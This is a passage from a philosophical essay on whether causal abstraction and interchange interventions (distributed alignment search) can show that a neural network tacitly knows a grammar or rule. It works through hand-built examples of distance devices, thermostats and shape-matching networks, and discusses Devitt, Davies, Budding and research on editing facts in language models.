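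The network in the article also has a second output, which is always 0, and the article's rule gives "true" when the first output is larger. By the article's own formula, the first output is larger exactly when the correct answer is "false", so the rule has the labels reversed. Geiger's code notebook for the article, *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, has the labels the right way round and adds $10^{-14}$ to the second output to break ties.

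The article's example uses pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square as the base, and square, pentagon, triangle, triangle as the source. In the base, the first pair matches, so neurons 1 to 4 are zero. For the triangle and the square, the first numbers differ by 0.682 + 0.812 = 1.494 and the second numbers by 0.456 − 0.333 = 0.123. So $u$ = 0, $v$ = 1.617 and $O$ = 1.617 − 0.99 × 1.617 ≈ 0.016, which means "no". In the source, the second pair matches. The pentagon and the square differ by 0.824 and 0.757, so $u$ = 1.581, $v$ = 0 and $O$ ≈ 0.016, which again means "no".

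We can now run the base again with one group of neurons taken from the source:

| | Base, no intervention | Neurons 5–8 from source | Neurons 1–4 from source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons 1–4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.757, 0.824, 0 |
| Neurons 5–8 | 1.494, 0, 0, 0.123 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.494, 0, 0, 0.123 |
| $u$ and $v$ | 0 and 1.617 | 0 and 0 | 1.581 and 1.617 |
| Output $O$ | 0.016 | 0 | −3.130 |
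| Network's answer | no | yes | yes |
| $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ in the high-level model | true, false | true, true | false, false |
| High-level answer | no | yes | yes |

The network and the high-level model agree in every column. The network answers "no" to both the base and the source, so a "yes" after a swap can't have been carried over from either. That "yes" depends on how the swapped group combines with the other one.

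There are 3⁴ = 81 possible inputs, so there are 81² = 6,561 swaps of this kind for each intermediate variable. If we change both variables at once and take each from its own source, there are 81³ = 531,441. We don't need to run them all, because $u$ and $v$ each have one of only four values after any swap. The distance between two shapes is 0 if they match, and otherwise 1.304 (pentagon and triangle), 1.581 (pentagon and square) or 1.617 (square and triangle). The reasoning about the three cases covers all sixteen combinations of these values. The high-level model is a constructive abstraction of this network. The alignment map for neurons 1 to 4 maps the state with four zeros to "true" and six other states, one for each ordered pair of different shapes, to "false".

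### Rotating the network's states

Training seldom produces groups as neat as these. A single neuron usually helps to carry several things at once, and then no division of neurons into groups will isolate any of them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the difficulty with a very small network for the word "and". Its inputs $p$ and $q$ are 1 for true and 0 for false. It has two hidden neurons:

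$$h_1 = 0.940p - 0.342q, \qquad h_2 = 0.342p + 0.940q$$

The network's output is $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$, which we read as "true" if it is positive. It is positive only when $p$ and $q$ are both 1, where it equals 0.079, so the network always gives the right answer.

The high-level model has one variable for $p$, one for $q$, and an output that is true when both are. Suppose we align $h_1$ with $p$ and $h_2$ with $q$, and choose a base input where only $q$ is true and a source input where both are true. In the high-level model, swapping in the source's value for $p$ makes the output true. In the network, the same swap changes $h_1$ to 0.598 and leaves $h_2$ at 0.940. The network's output is about −0.26, which counts as false, so the high-level model's prediction fails.

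But 0.940 and 0.342 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees. If we plot $p$ and $q$ as a point on a plane, the hidden layer rotates the plane by 20 degrees. We can rotate it back to get coordinates equal to $p$ and $q$. We then swap the first coordinate, rotate the plane by 20 degrees again, and let the network finish. The hidden neurons now hold 0.598 and 1.282, and the output is 0.079, as the high-level model predicted. The outputs of all the other swaps also match its predictions.

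Turning the plane back is an example of a translation, a one-to-one re-description of the network's states in different variables that loses no information. A high-level model is an abstraction under translation of a network if it is a constructive abstraction of the network after some translation. An intervention on a translated variable usually changes several neurons together. Geiger and colleagues require these combined changes to behave like ordinary changes to single variables, so that the order doesn't matter when we change two different variables, and a second change to the same variable replaces the first.

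The "and" network also shows how to read interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output the high-level model predicts. Four possible bases and four possible sources make 16 swaps of $h_1$ and 16 of $h_2$. Without the rotation, the alignment is wrong, yet 30 of the 32 swaps give the predicted output, an accuracy of 94 per cent. This is less impressive than it sounds, since the correct answer is "false" in 24 of the 32 cases and a device that always said "false" would score 75 per cent. The accuracy therefore depends on which swaps we try and how often we try each. If the base and the source are always the same input, it equals the network's ordinary accuracy.

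Nobody knows in advance which rotation will suit a trained network, so the 2023 paper introduced distributed alignment search to learn one. The researcher picks a layer, decides how many of its rotated coordinates each high-level variable gets, and starts with some rotation. The program then does the following for many pairs of inputs:

1. It runs the base and the source through the network up to that layer, and rotates both lists of activations.
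2. It copies the coordinates for one variable from the source into the base, rotates the result back, and runs the remaining layers.
3. It compares the output with the high-level model's prediction and adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the error.

The network's weights stay fixed, and coordinates that no variable uses can hold whatever is irrelevant to the high-level model. Checking every grouping of neurons would be far slower. If each of 16 neurons can belong to $Y_1$, $Y_2$ or neither, there are 3¹⁶ groupings, or about 43 million. The original method set the number of coordinates per variable by trial and error, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns this number too, by giving each coordinate a weight between 0 and 1.

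The algorithm comes from the researcher, who proposes it first and then searches for a place in the network where it fits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls methods of this type "what-then-where".

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained an ordinary network on the "same relation" task and then ran the search. The search found a rotation with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent. Groups of whole neurons had not given a constructive abstraction of the network, so without the rotation a researcher could easily have concluded that the network didn't use the three-step method.

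### Copies of the input

A high-level model can score 100 per cent even when the layer tested does none of the comparing that the model describes. Suppose the first layer of a network only copies the four shapes, and later layers do all the comparing. We can group the copies of the first two shapes and count every matching pair as "true". Swapping this group has the same effect as swapping the shapes themselves, so if the network always gives the right answer, every swap will have the predicted result, and the high-level model will be a correct abstraction.

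Geiger, Wu and colleagues found a case like this in a language model they had trained further to decide whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. Their high-level model had a variable for whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal", and the search found a perfect alignment for this variable too. But the aligned state in the network consisted of two parts, one for each word, so it recorded the words rather than the relation between them. They could not break down the aligned states in the "same relation" network in this way, and concluded that it does compute whether each pair matches.

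The same problem arises for grammars. The two grammars for the small language of sentences like "the dog barked" group the words differently, and we can turn each into a causal model that accepts or rejects three-word strings. One model has a variable for whether the first two words are a determiner and a noun, and the other has a variable for whether the last two are a noun and a verb. If a layer of the network only copies the three words, and the network accepts the right strings, both models will pass with a perfect score, one by matching its variable to the first two copies and the other by matching its variable to the last two. To favour one grammar, a researcher would have to find a layer where the network has already combined the words, and check that the state there no longer breaks down into separate words.

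### Implementation, and what a perfect score licenses

Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that a system implements a computation if and only if the computation, written as a causal model, is an abstraction under translation of the system, relative to some suitable class of translations. Philosophers had long asked what makes it true that a brain, or a piece of silicon, is running a particular algorithm. An early answer required only a mapping from the system's states to the algorithm's states, but this counted far too many systems as running a given algorithm. David Chalmers also required the causal relations between the system's parts to match those in the algorithm, and the new thesis is a precise version of that requirement.

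Some systems also count even though they may not seem to qualify. The three authors describe a circuit for the "same relation" task that computes $D_1$, whether the first pair matches, and $D_2$, the final answer, which it works out from all four shapes in one step. No part of the circuit holds the information that the second pair matches. But the second pair matches exactly when $D_1$ and $D_2$ have the same value, so we can re-describe the circuit's state as $D_1$ together with whether $D_1$ equals $D_2$. Under this description, the circuit is exactly the three-step model, with $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ as its variables. Setting $Y_1$ to true now means fixing $D_1$ at true in the original circuit and rewiring $D_2$ so that it depends only on the second pair.

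The authors accept that this circuit implements the three-step algorithm, though they grant that many people would deny it. They argue that this reluctance comes from our ideas about good explanations and not from anything missing in the implementation. We can still use the three-step model to control the circuit, and to change one variable without disturbing the other. The class of allowed translations is a bigger concern. Most work on language models allows only linear translations, such as rotations, and the authors know of no variable in a large pretrained language model that needs anything else. But small networks trained to repeat sequences do have non-linear representations, so allowing only rotations could miss real structure. If every translation were allowed, then under mild conditions any network would implement any algorithm that solves the same task, and the thesis would need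 some other way to separate the interesting cases.

For a given map, a perfect score still lets us make predictions. In the hand-built network, we can work out the result of any of the 531,441 double swaps from the shapes alone. But the predictions hold only for interventions that the map translates. The map covers a change to neurons 1 to 4 together, but not a change to only two of them, and it assigns values only to states that the group reaches on some input. Interchange interventions meet both conditions, because every state they put into a group comes from an actual run.

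Outside those limits the high-level model can fail badly. Suppose we set neuron 1 to 0.007 and neurons 2 to 4 to zero, a state that none of the three shapes can produce. If the second pair is triangle and square, $O$ is about 0.002 and the answer is "no", as if the first pair matched. If the second pair is pentagon and triangle, $O$ is about −0.001 and the answer is "yes", as if the first pair didn't match. So neither "true" nor "false" is the right value for this state, and no alignment map could give it a right value. A fourth shape could produce the state in an ordinary run. If its first number were 0.007 below the square's and its second number were the same as the square's, the network would get the input (square, fourth shape, triangle, square) wrong, although it gets all 81 of the original inputs right.

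## If a grammar abstracts a network, does the network draw on what the grammar says?

A researcher with a perfect score for a grammar can predict, in the grammar's own terms, what the network will do when she swaps its states. It is tempting to go further and say that the network processes sentences by using what the grammar says about them, which is a claim at Peacocke's level 1.5. The argument for going further is something like this:

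1. The grammar, written as a causal model, is an abstraction of the network.
2. If a causal model is an abstraction of a network, the network has states that play the parts of the model's variables, and its transitions between those states mirror the model's rules.
3. If a mechanism's transitions mirror a rule, the mechanism draws on the information that the rule states.
4. So the network draws on the information that the grammar's rules state.

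The dispute is about premise 3. Premise 1 is an experimental finding, and premise 2 follows from the definition of causal abstraction for the states and changes that the alignment map covers. "Mirror" here means that whenever the states standing in for a rule's inputs have certain values, the state standing in for its output has the value the rule gives.

As it stands, premise 3 is too strong. Epidemiologists sometimes replace a detailed model of people infecting each other with a simple one whose three variables are the numbers of people who are susceptible, infected and recovered. If the simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one, the course of the epidemic mirrors the simple model's equations. But the epidemic doesn't draw on information about epidemics, since none of its states stands for anything. Anyone who wants to keep premise 3 has to restrict it to mechanisms whose states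 have contents, and explain how a network's states get theirs.

### Where the contents could come from

The best case for the inference comes from Geiger and colleagues' paper on implementation. They assume that the inputs and outputs already have contents, set aside how they get them, and ask what gives content to the states in between. In the "same relation" task, some states stand for a pentagon or a square, and others for "yes" or "no". In the high-level model, $Y_2$ is true exactly when the third and fourth shapes match, and the answer depends on $Y_2$ just as it should depend on whether they match. On their account, $Y_2$ stands for the fact that the second pair matches because it plays this role. The neurons that align with $Y_2$ play the corresponding role in the network, so they inherit its content. In the hand-built network, neurons 5 to 8 would therefore represent whether the second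 pair matches. This proposal is functionalist, meaning that a state's content depends on what the state does in the system.

If the proposal is right, a network that mirrors a rule seems to need little more to draw on it, on Peacocke's own account. Balcarras (2023), in *Functionalism and tacit knowledge of grammar*, groups him with Evans and Davies because all three require a speaker's causal structure to mirror the structure of the grammar. In the 1989 paper that Balcarras quotes, Peacocke requires a mechanism in the speaker that "uses the transition-type expressed by the rule". For the rule that a determiner and a noun form a noun phrase, the mechanism must be able to move a listener from a state with the content that "the" is a determiner and "dog" is a noun to a state with the content that "the dog" is a noun phrase. A network with inherited contents and the right transitions seems to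 meet this condition.

Peacocke does require more of the states themselves. A state about the meaning of "man", for example, has to be connected with the speaker's concept of a man, the ability to recognise the word, and a general grasp of predication. Geiger and colleagues' assumption about inputs and outputs supplies some of these connections, but it is a large assumption to make about a language model, whose inputs are pieces of words and whose outputs are probabilities.

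Balcarras raises a different problem. A state's causal role may not settle which rule a system follows. He imagines a man, Floyd, who speaks English, except that in his language any definite description with 100,000 or more words means the cat. Floyd's brain has the structure of the grammar for this language, but the same structure also fits a grammar on which those long descriptions mean the mouse. A follower of Peacocke could reply that Floyd's mechanism would put him in a state with the content "the cat". Balcarras then asks what gives the state that content. If the answer is the state's role in the system, he argues, we can reassign the contents to suit the mouse grammar, and the roles will fit just as well.

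Geiger and colleagues could rule out cruder cases with their assumption about inputs and outputs. For example, if we swap some of the words in a grammar for others, it keeps its structure but generates different sentences, so it won't match the network's inputs. Floyd's case is harder because no sentence that anyone will ever say distinguishes the cat grammar from the mouse grammar. The same goes for any two grammars that differ only on inputs nobody has given the network. Both can be abstractions of the network, but they contradict each other, so it can't draw on all the information in both. At most, premise 3 would let us conclude that the network draws on what the grammars that fit it have in common.

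Balcarras asks the larger question of whether the grammar in a speaker's head could fix what the speaker's words mean. He concludes that either it doesn't, or tacit knowledge of grammar is not a matter of functional role and computation, and he prefers the first option.

### Rules of the product and rules of the process

The main objection to premise 3 is that a grammar might describe what a network does without the network using the grammar. Michael Devitt argued for something similar about speakers in "Linguistics Is Not Psychology", his chapter in Barber's *Epistemology of Language* (2003). One of his examples is the honeybee, which returns to the hive after finding distant food and dances on the vertical face of the comb. The angle between its run and the vertical equals the angle, seen from the hive, between the food and the point on the horizon beneath the sun. Scientists had long known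 this rule when Devitt wrote, but they still didn't know how the bee follows it. Devitt thinks we have no reason to assume that the bee calculates the angle, and he doubts that it can even represent what it would need to do so.

He calls the rule for the dance a structure rule, because it concerns the product. A processing rule governs how the bee makes the product. The processing has to respect the structure rules, meaning that, mistakes aside, its products obey them. But the structure rules don't have to be among the processing rules. Devitt's clearest case is a machine that derives formulas of logic from other formulas. Everything it prints is a well-formed formula, and so obeys the logic's rules of formation. But the machine works by rules of inference, none of which is a rule of formation.

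Devitt also separates the rules that govern a process from the rules that a system represents. A mechanical calculator has rules of arithmetic built into it, but it doesn't represent them. On his view, linguists' evidence for a grammar mostly shows that it is true of the sentences people produce. The minimal conclusion about speakers is that something in them respects the grammar. Critics of psychological claims about grammar often object that nobody knows which of several equivalent grammars speakers use. Devitt replies that speakers may use none of them, because all of these grammars may contain the wrong sort of rules for processing sentences.

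Respecting a rule, in Devitt's sense, is the same as conforming to it. An interchange intervention can show more than that. Suppose a researcher found a state in the bee that stood for the angle and replaced it with the same bee's state after a different flight. If the dance turned to match the other flight, she would have learned something about the process that produces the dance as well as about the dance itself, which is the product.

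But Devitt's question comes up again on a smaller scale. An abstraction gives the values of the network's states at certain points, one for each variable in the high-level model. Between two neighbouring points, it requires only that given inputs produce the right output. So each step of the network has to respect the corresponding rule, and we can ask, as Devitt asks of the bee, whether the rule is part of how that step works.

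### A window five metres away

The devices for finding distances show how this matters. Suppose they now have a harder task. There is a window $w$ metres away, and the device has to say how far beyond it the object is. A causal model for this task first finds the distance $D$ and then subtracts:

$$D = P/R, \qquad Y = D - w$$

In the base input, an object 1.8 metres tall takes up 0.09 radians and the window is 5 metres away. The object is 20 metres away, so the answer is 15. In the source input, an object 1.5 metres tall takes up 0.05 radians and the window is 8 metres away. That object is 30 metres away, so the answer is 22. If we run the model on the base and give $D$ its value from the source, we get 30 − 5 = 25, which is the answer to neither input.

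Four devices can do the task:

- The divider divides the size by the angle, and then subtracts $w$.
- The logarithm device (the subtractor from before) subtracts the logarithm of the angle from that of the size. In one last step, it raises 10 to the power of the result and takes away $w$, so it never holds the distance itself.
- The two-step table looks up the distance among its 1,500 entries and then subtracts $w$.
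- The big table copies the size, the angle and $w$ into a register, and looks up the answer for that combination. If it allows 20 different window distances, it has 30,000 entries.

| Device | Swapped state, from base to source | Answer after the swap | How we get $D$ from the state | Draws on $D = P/R$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divider | 20 → 30 | 25 | read it off | yes |
| Logarithm device | 1.301 → 1.477 | 25 | raise 10 to that power | yes |
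| Two-step table | 20 → 30 | 25 | read it off | no |
| Big table | (1.8, 0.09) → (1.5, 0.05) | 25 | divide one number by the other | no |

All four devices give 25, and would also pass every other swap of this kind. The big table passes for the same reason as the network that only copied its input. The table's swapped state is still two separate numbers, so a careful researcher would notice that it hasn't yet worked out a distance.

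The two-step table has no such giveaway and is a real counterexample to premise 3. Its inputs stand for sizes and angles, and its middle state stands for a distance on Geiger and colleagues' proposal or any other sensible one. Its transitions mirror the rule $D = P/R$. For example, it goes from 1.8 and 0.09 to 20, and from 1.5 and 0.05 to 30. But it gets each distance from a separate entry and, as we saw, draws on 1,500 particular facts. So a state can inherit its content from its causal role without the mechanism drawing on the rule that its transitions mirror.

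For the two-step table, the swap shows that the device finds the distance separately from dealing with the window. A distance of 30 metres with a window at 5 metres gives 25, although no run had combined them. The result also supports the subtraction rule, but only by showing that the last step conforms to it. The last step might still be another table, with an entry for each combination of distance and window.

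### Passing states and standing principles

Pereplyotchik separates the rules of a grammar from the structures they assign, which helps to explain why the swap can't distinguish the divider from the two-step table. In *Psychological and Computational Models of Sentence Processing*, a blog post about *Psychosyntax*, he calls a listener's representations of those structures mental phrase markers and says they typically last for milliseconds. The rules, which he calls mental syntactic principles, are part of the standing structure of the listener's language system.

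His example is a sentence that begins "Have the sick soldiers". The listener's system has standing principles that an auxiliary verb at the start of a sentence introduces a question and that the noun phrase after it will be the subject. When the listener hears "have", the system forms a phrase marker in which "have" is an auxiliary that introduces a question. From this marker and the two principles, it predicts that "the sick soldiers" will be the subject. If we could swap the marker for one from a sentence in which "have" introduces a command, we would expect the system to treat "the sick soldiers" differently.

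An interchange intervention changes a passing state and leaves the standing states alone. In a neural network, it changes activations but not weights. In the two-step table, it changes 20 to 30 but none of the 1,500 entries. The swap still gives us indirect evidence about the standing states, because the output depends on how the rest of the system responds to the new passing state. After enough swaps, we can be confident that the system is disposed to respond as the rule requires, but we don't learn whether one standing state or 1,500 are responsible for that disposition.

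For Pereplyotchik, that difference decides whether a system embodies a rule. Following Davies, he requires each rule to have its own causal common factor. To test for this, we have to change the standing structure. If we rewire the divider to divide by twice the angle, it halves every distance. If we change the table's entry for 1.8 and 0.09 from 20 to 10, the device will place this object 5 metres beyond the window, but its other 1,499 distances won't change. Evans hoped to find the same contrast in how speakers lose words, and Davies in how they revise rules.

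Pereplyotchik's earlier paper, *Psychological and Computational Models of Language Comprehension* (2011), uses embodiment against Devitt. It starts from three kinds of theory that Ed Stabler distinguished in 1983. A theory may specify which function a system computes, which program it uses to compute that function, or which program it has stored in memory. A hardwired circuit can run a program without storing one. Stabler argued that we have no evidence that brains store a grammar, and Devitt concluded that we have no reason to think they represent one.

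Pereplyotchik replies that a system can represent a grammar without storing it. Suppose a machine parses sentences by consulting a stored list of rules, and someone builds a circuit that performs the same computations with everything wired in. To wire in the program, the builder must also wire in the rules it consults, so the circuit still uses those rules as data even though it contains no list of them.

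I would accept this for a circuit that copies the machine part by part, for the same reason that the divider draws on the formula that the programmable calculator stores. This case shows that Devitt can't rule out a grammar just because it is only built in. But for a limited stock of sentences, somebody could build a circuit with the answers wired in instead of the rules. It would assign the same structures to those sentences without using the rules as data. We can't distinguish the two circuits by their behaviour, and we might not be able to do so with interchange interventions either if the wired-in answers were the values of intermediate variables.

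### Would looser maps help?

Level 1.5 groups the divider with the logarithm device because they use the same information about distance in different notations. Whether causal abstraction also groups them depends on the alignment map. If the map can take exponentials, we can use $D = 10^L$, where $L$ is the middle state of the logarithm device. This turns 1.301 into 20 and 1.477 into 30, and the dividing model is then an abstraction of the device.

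A linear map has the form $D = aL + b$, and to get 20 and 30 right, $a$ must be about 56.8 and $b$ about −53.9. Suppose an object 2 metres tall takes up 0.05 radians. The dividing model correctly gives its distance as 40 metres, but the map turns the device's middle state, 1.602, into 37.1. So the model fails to match the device on an ordinary run, before we have swapped anything. No other choice of $a$ and $b$ would work, because the logarithm isn't a linear function.

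The usual restriction to linear translations doesn't exclude the logarithm device, because it doesn't apply to the alignment map. That map can be any function whose outputs include every value of the variable, so it can be an exponential. To exclude the device, we would have to restrict the alignment map too, which distributed alignment search doesn't do. It checks the output after each swap, which doesn't require knowing which distance 1.477 stands for, so the device would get a perfect score.

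Looser maps therefore bring abstraction closer to level 1.5 in one respect, since they ignore differences of notation. A strictly linear map groups the divider with the two-step table and leaves out the logarithm device, whereas level 1.5 groups the divider with the logarithm device and leaves out the table. But if we loosen the map enough that it can divide, the big table counts as well, because the map does the division that the device doesn't do. Allowing a linear map followed by an exponential and nothing else would let in the logarithm device and keep out the big table, but the big table would count again if somebody relabelled its rows and columns with logarithms. And even the strictest map lets in the two-step table, because its middle state is the distance. I doubt that any restriction on maps would pick out level 1.5, because a map specifies how to read a device's states, and these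 devices differ in how they get from one state to the next.

Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that if every map is allowed, then under mild conditions a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. Geiger and colleagues report that Sutter and colleagues had great trouble finding such maps in experiments, even when they trained networks of several layers to do it. Geiger and colleagues still count these cases as implementation, but not every implementation gives a good explanation. We usually want to know what a system will do with inputs we haven't tried, and a map made to fit the old inputs may be no help in predicting that.

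They give the example of a child who solves the "same relation" task with shapes and smiling or frowning faces. If the child uses the three-step method, we would expect it to succeed with up and down arrows too, provided it can tell them apart. They also cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that identifying causal variables in language models with linear maps helped to predict how a model would do on altered versions of a task. In one such task, the model has to say whether a price lies between two numbers, and the price might be in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

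The distance devices differ in the same way. An object 3.5 metres tall that takes up 0.07 radians is 50 metres away, or 45 metres beyond a window at 5 metres. The divider and the logarithm device will give 45, but neither table has a row for 3.5 metres. All four devices had scored perfectly on the same swaps, so the scores didn't reveal this difference. The logarithm device gets the right answer even though it needs a non-linear map, so a non-linear map isn't always a bad sign. We should worry more about a map that does the computation the device is supposed to do.

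### Using the formula without finding the distance

We can also ask whether a device that draws on $D = P/R$ must have the dividing model as an abstraction. A fifth device calculates $(P - wR)/R$. At five metres, an angle of 0.09 radians spans 5 × 0.09 = 0.45 metres. The device subtracts this from 1.8 to get 1.35, then divides by 0.09 to get 15, the right answer. It relies on the fact that size is distance times angle, which is the distance formula rearranged. By the standard we used for the logarithm device, it draws on the same information as the divider.

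But the device never computes how far away the object is. Its middle states are 1.35 and 0.09, which are enough to determine the answer but not the distance. For the source input, they are 1.1 and 0.05. If we swap both into the base run, the device gives 22, the answer for the source. If we swap only the first, it gives about 12.2, and if we swap only the second, it gives 27. None of these swaps gives 25, which the dividing model predicts. We can get 25 by swapping the size and the angle before the device processes them, but that would work on any device that gives the right answers.

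Under Geiger and colleagues' most permissive translations, the dividing model would count as an abstraction of the device. We could describe the device with a new variable equal to 1.35/0.09 + $w$, which is 20. To set this variable to 30, we would have to rewire the device so that its first middle state changed with the window. Geiger and colleagues accept a similar description of their circuit for the "same relation" task, and accept that the vehicle of the content is then an operation on the circuit, not a set of its states. But translations this permissive would also make the model an abstraction of devices that draw on quite different information.

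So neither claim entails the other. The two-step table has the dividing model as an abstraction but doesn't draw on the formula, while the fifth device draws on the formula but fails the test unless we allow very loose maps. The fifth device may be less of a worry for grammars, though. Suppose a parser builds "the dog barked" in one step from a determiner, a noun and a verb, and has no state for "the dog". There seems little reason to credit it with the information that "the" and "dog" form a unit. If a thorough search finds no state for the noun phrase, that is evidence against the level 1.5 claim. Finding one removes an obstacle to the claim but doesn't establish it.

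## What has to be added to a causal match to make it tacit knowledge?

Two thermostats can match the same rule in the same causal test even though only one seems to contain the rule. A comparator thermostat has one part that compares the room temperature with the dial setting and turns on the heating if the room is colder. A relay bank has a separate relay for every combination of temperature and setting, and an engineer has wired each one to "on" or "off" in advance. If both devices have settings from 16 to 25 degrees and measure temperatures from 10 to 29, in whole degrees, the bank needs 20 × 10 = 200 relays, of which 105 turn on the heating. In both devices, the wire to the boiler is live exactly when the room is colder than the setting. If we give this wire the state it would have at another temperature and setting, the boiler responds as it should under the rule for those values.

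Philosophers have proposed several conditions that might separate the comparator from the relay bank. Martin Davies's conditions are about rules, while those of Jacqueline Harding, Nicholas Shea and Fred Dretske are mostly about when a state inside a system stands for something, which a level 1.5 explanation also needs. The trained "same relation" network that Geiger and colleagues discuss is a useful third case, because researchers have examined its inner states closely.

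### One component for each pattern

In 1990 Davies asked what it would take for a neural network to know a rule that it doesn't store as a statement, and he gave three conditions. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), Budding explains them with an imaginary network that completes prompts about sights in Paris and Berlin, such as "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to".

- The network's inputs and outputs must stand for something. Only then can we group prompts by meaning, and notice that several differently worded ones concern the Eiffel Tower.
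- Each such pattern must have its causal common factor. A network that had memorised every prompt separately would give the same answers without meeting this condition.
- The inputs that fall under a pattern must share a physical property that engages the common factor, because a component can respond only to physical features of the state that reaches it. Davies calls this property "syntactic", but it has nothing to do with grammar.

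The comparator thermostat meets all three conditions. One voltage stands for the temperature and another for the setting. Whenever the room is too cold, the first voltage is lower than the second, and the comparator responds to that difference. If it goes out of adjustment and turns the heating on only when the room is more than two degrees colder than the setting, 20 of the 200 answers change at once, two for each setting. In the relay bank, a broken relay affects only one answer. The relay for 18 degrees and a setting of 21 responds only to that combination, not to the fact that 18 is less than 21. All the current goes through one wire to the boiler, but that wire would work just as well if the engineer had wired the relays at random, so it is no more sensitive to the rule than the ear is to the word "a".

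The "same relation" network is harder to classify. We assume that its inputs stand for shapes, and its perfect score means that all the matching first pairs affect the answer through one aligned state. But the swaps don't change the weights, so we don't know whether the network has one standing part that handles all those pairs, or many.

### Davies's case against networks, and Budding's reply

Davies denied that neural networks, then called connectionist networks, meet the condition about a shared property, because of what Paul Smolensky had named the dimension shift. In a symbolic program, the symbol for coffee is the same wherever it occurs. A network represents a word as a pattern over many units, and the pattern varies with the context, so the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs slightly from the one in "a cup of coffee". If the patterns have no property in common, nothing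 ensures that they engage the same component. Davies thought it only approximately true that such a network tacitly knows a rule.

Smolensky thought something similar about grammars. Clark calls Smolensky's account "Newtonian" because it treats a classical grammar as a description of an idealised part of the network's behaviour, much as Newton's laws describe bodies well if they don't move too fast. On this account, the network's behaviour isn't due to any knowledge of the grammar. Clark contrasts this with a "rogue" account, on which a network contains two systems, or has two aspects, one of which embodies the grammar.

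Budding accepts Davies's other conditions but thinks this one is too strict for language models. She proposes that inputs with similar meanings only need to be close together in the space of possible activations. A language model's first layer, the embedding layer, turns each word into a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. The model can then process similar inputs in similar ways even though their activation patterns aren't identical.

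She may have conceded more than she needed to. Suppose a word's pattern has two numbers, and a unit in the next layer switches on when the first exceeds the second by more than 0.5. If "coffee" is (0.9, 0.1) in one phrase and (0.8, 0.2) in the other, the differences are 0.8 and 0.6, so the unit switches on both times. The patterns differ but share a property, and the unit responds to it. The comparator thermostat works the same way. Its voltages for 10 degrees and a setting of 16 are quite unlike those for 24 degrees and a setting of 25. If Davies's condition demanded identical patterns, the comparator would fail it, which he can hardly have wanted.

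The dimension shift also starts later in a language model than Budding suggests. She describes a word's embedding as already reflecting its context. In a standard transformer language model, the embedding layer gives "coffee" the same list of numbers in every sentence, apart from any information about its position. Later layers add the context. So for single words, the model starts with the kind of identical pattern that Davies thought networks lacked.

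However, how close inputs are at the start of the network doesn't settle which ones go through the same component. "Paris" and "Berlin" occur in similar contexts and so have similar embeddings, but prompts about them need different answers. Two descriptions of the Eiffel Tower may have no words in common and still need the same answer. We need to intervene on the network to find out which inputs share a component.

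### A fact that moved to Rome

Budding's evidence of this kind is a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on early language models such as GPT-J. To find where a model stores a fact like the location of the Eiffel Tower, they corrupted the model's activations until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored them one part at a time to see which parts brought the answer back. They called this causal tracing. The parts that mattered were in the middle layers, in the MLP modules, which process the activations for each word separately. Meng and colleagues proposed that a module works like a list of keys and values, in which the key "Eiffel Tower" retrieves properties of the tower, including its location. They then calculated a small change to one module's weights that would make the same key retrieve Rome.

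If the module is a causal common factor for this fact, the change should affect every prompt about the tower's location and no others. Tests of both predictions gave high but imperfect scores. The edited models gave the new location in response to paraphrases as well as the original prompt. In one example, after an edit had moved the tower to Berlin, the model described a walker passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. This kind of test goes further than swapping activations because it changes the network's standing structure.

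But a successful edit at a location is poor evidence that the model kept the fact there. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues replicated the results, and found that edits in other parts of the model worked about as well as edits where causal tracing had located the fact. They concluded that the place where tracing locates a fact isn't always the best place to edit it. Something similar could happen in the relay bank. Suppose the dial has a separate wire for each setting, and an electrician cuts the one for 20 degrees. The heating now stays off at the ten temperatures from 10 to 19 where it should come on, and nothing else changes. One cut has changed all ten answers, even though a separate relay had been producing each of them.

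Budding reports the replication and draws a cautious conclusion. She says that a common factor might be spread over several layers, and that an edit might also disturb unrelated answers, since networks often use the same units for several jobs. I would add that the 2022 experiment was about single facts. The pattern it found covers different ways of asking one question, whereas a rule of grammar covers sentences about anything. The experiment does support the claim that many wordings of a question converge on some shared machinery.

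Schröder (1998), in *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought*, raises a different objection to Davies's account: it groups distributed networks with lookup tables, since both fail the test for a common factor. This seems wrong if the network can handle new inputs and the table can't. Schröder proposes a modified version, which he connects with the idea that one physical basis can underlie many dispositions, as a single set of weights might underlie a network's responses to "coffee" in every phrase. He also suggests that an implicit rule could be psychologically real without being a cause in its own right. That would be a considerable retreat from Evans and Davies, who relied on causes to distinguish one theory from another. If we no longer claim that the rule has any causal role, we need some other reason to attribute it to the speaker rather than to the linguist.

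### States that can be wrong

Davies doesn't require the common factor itself to stand for anything, and Budding follows him in this. Peacocke does need contentful states inside the mechanism, so he needs to know when a state has a content. Geiger and colleagues use three criteria that Harding set out in earlier work. A state represents a property, in the context of a task, if

1. the state carries information about the property,
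2. the system uses that information to perform the task, and
3. the state can misrepresent the property.

The second criterion is needed because a state can carry information that the system doesn't use. The thermostat's plastic case expands slightly as the room warms up, so its size carries information about the temperature, but nothing in the device depends on its size. Similarly, researchers can often work out a property from a layer's activations although later layers ignore it. The third criterion lets us say that a state is wrong. If a state stood for whatever caused it, it could never be wrong, and "represents" would mean no more than "varies with".

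All three devices seem to meet Harding's criteria. In both the comparator thermostat and the relay bank, the wire to the boiler carries the information that the room is colder than the setting, the boiler depends on it, and a draught on the sensor can make the wire live in a warm room. The criteria therefore don't separate the two thermostats. This isn't a fault, because the criteria are about whether a state has a content, and the wire has the same content in both devices. In the "same relation" network, the aligned states carry the information that a pair matches, and the swaps show that the rest of the network uses it.

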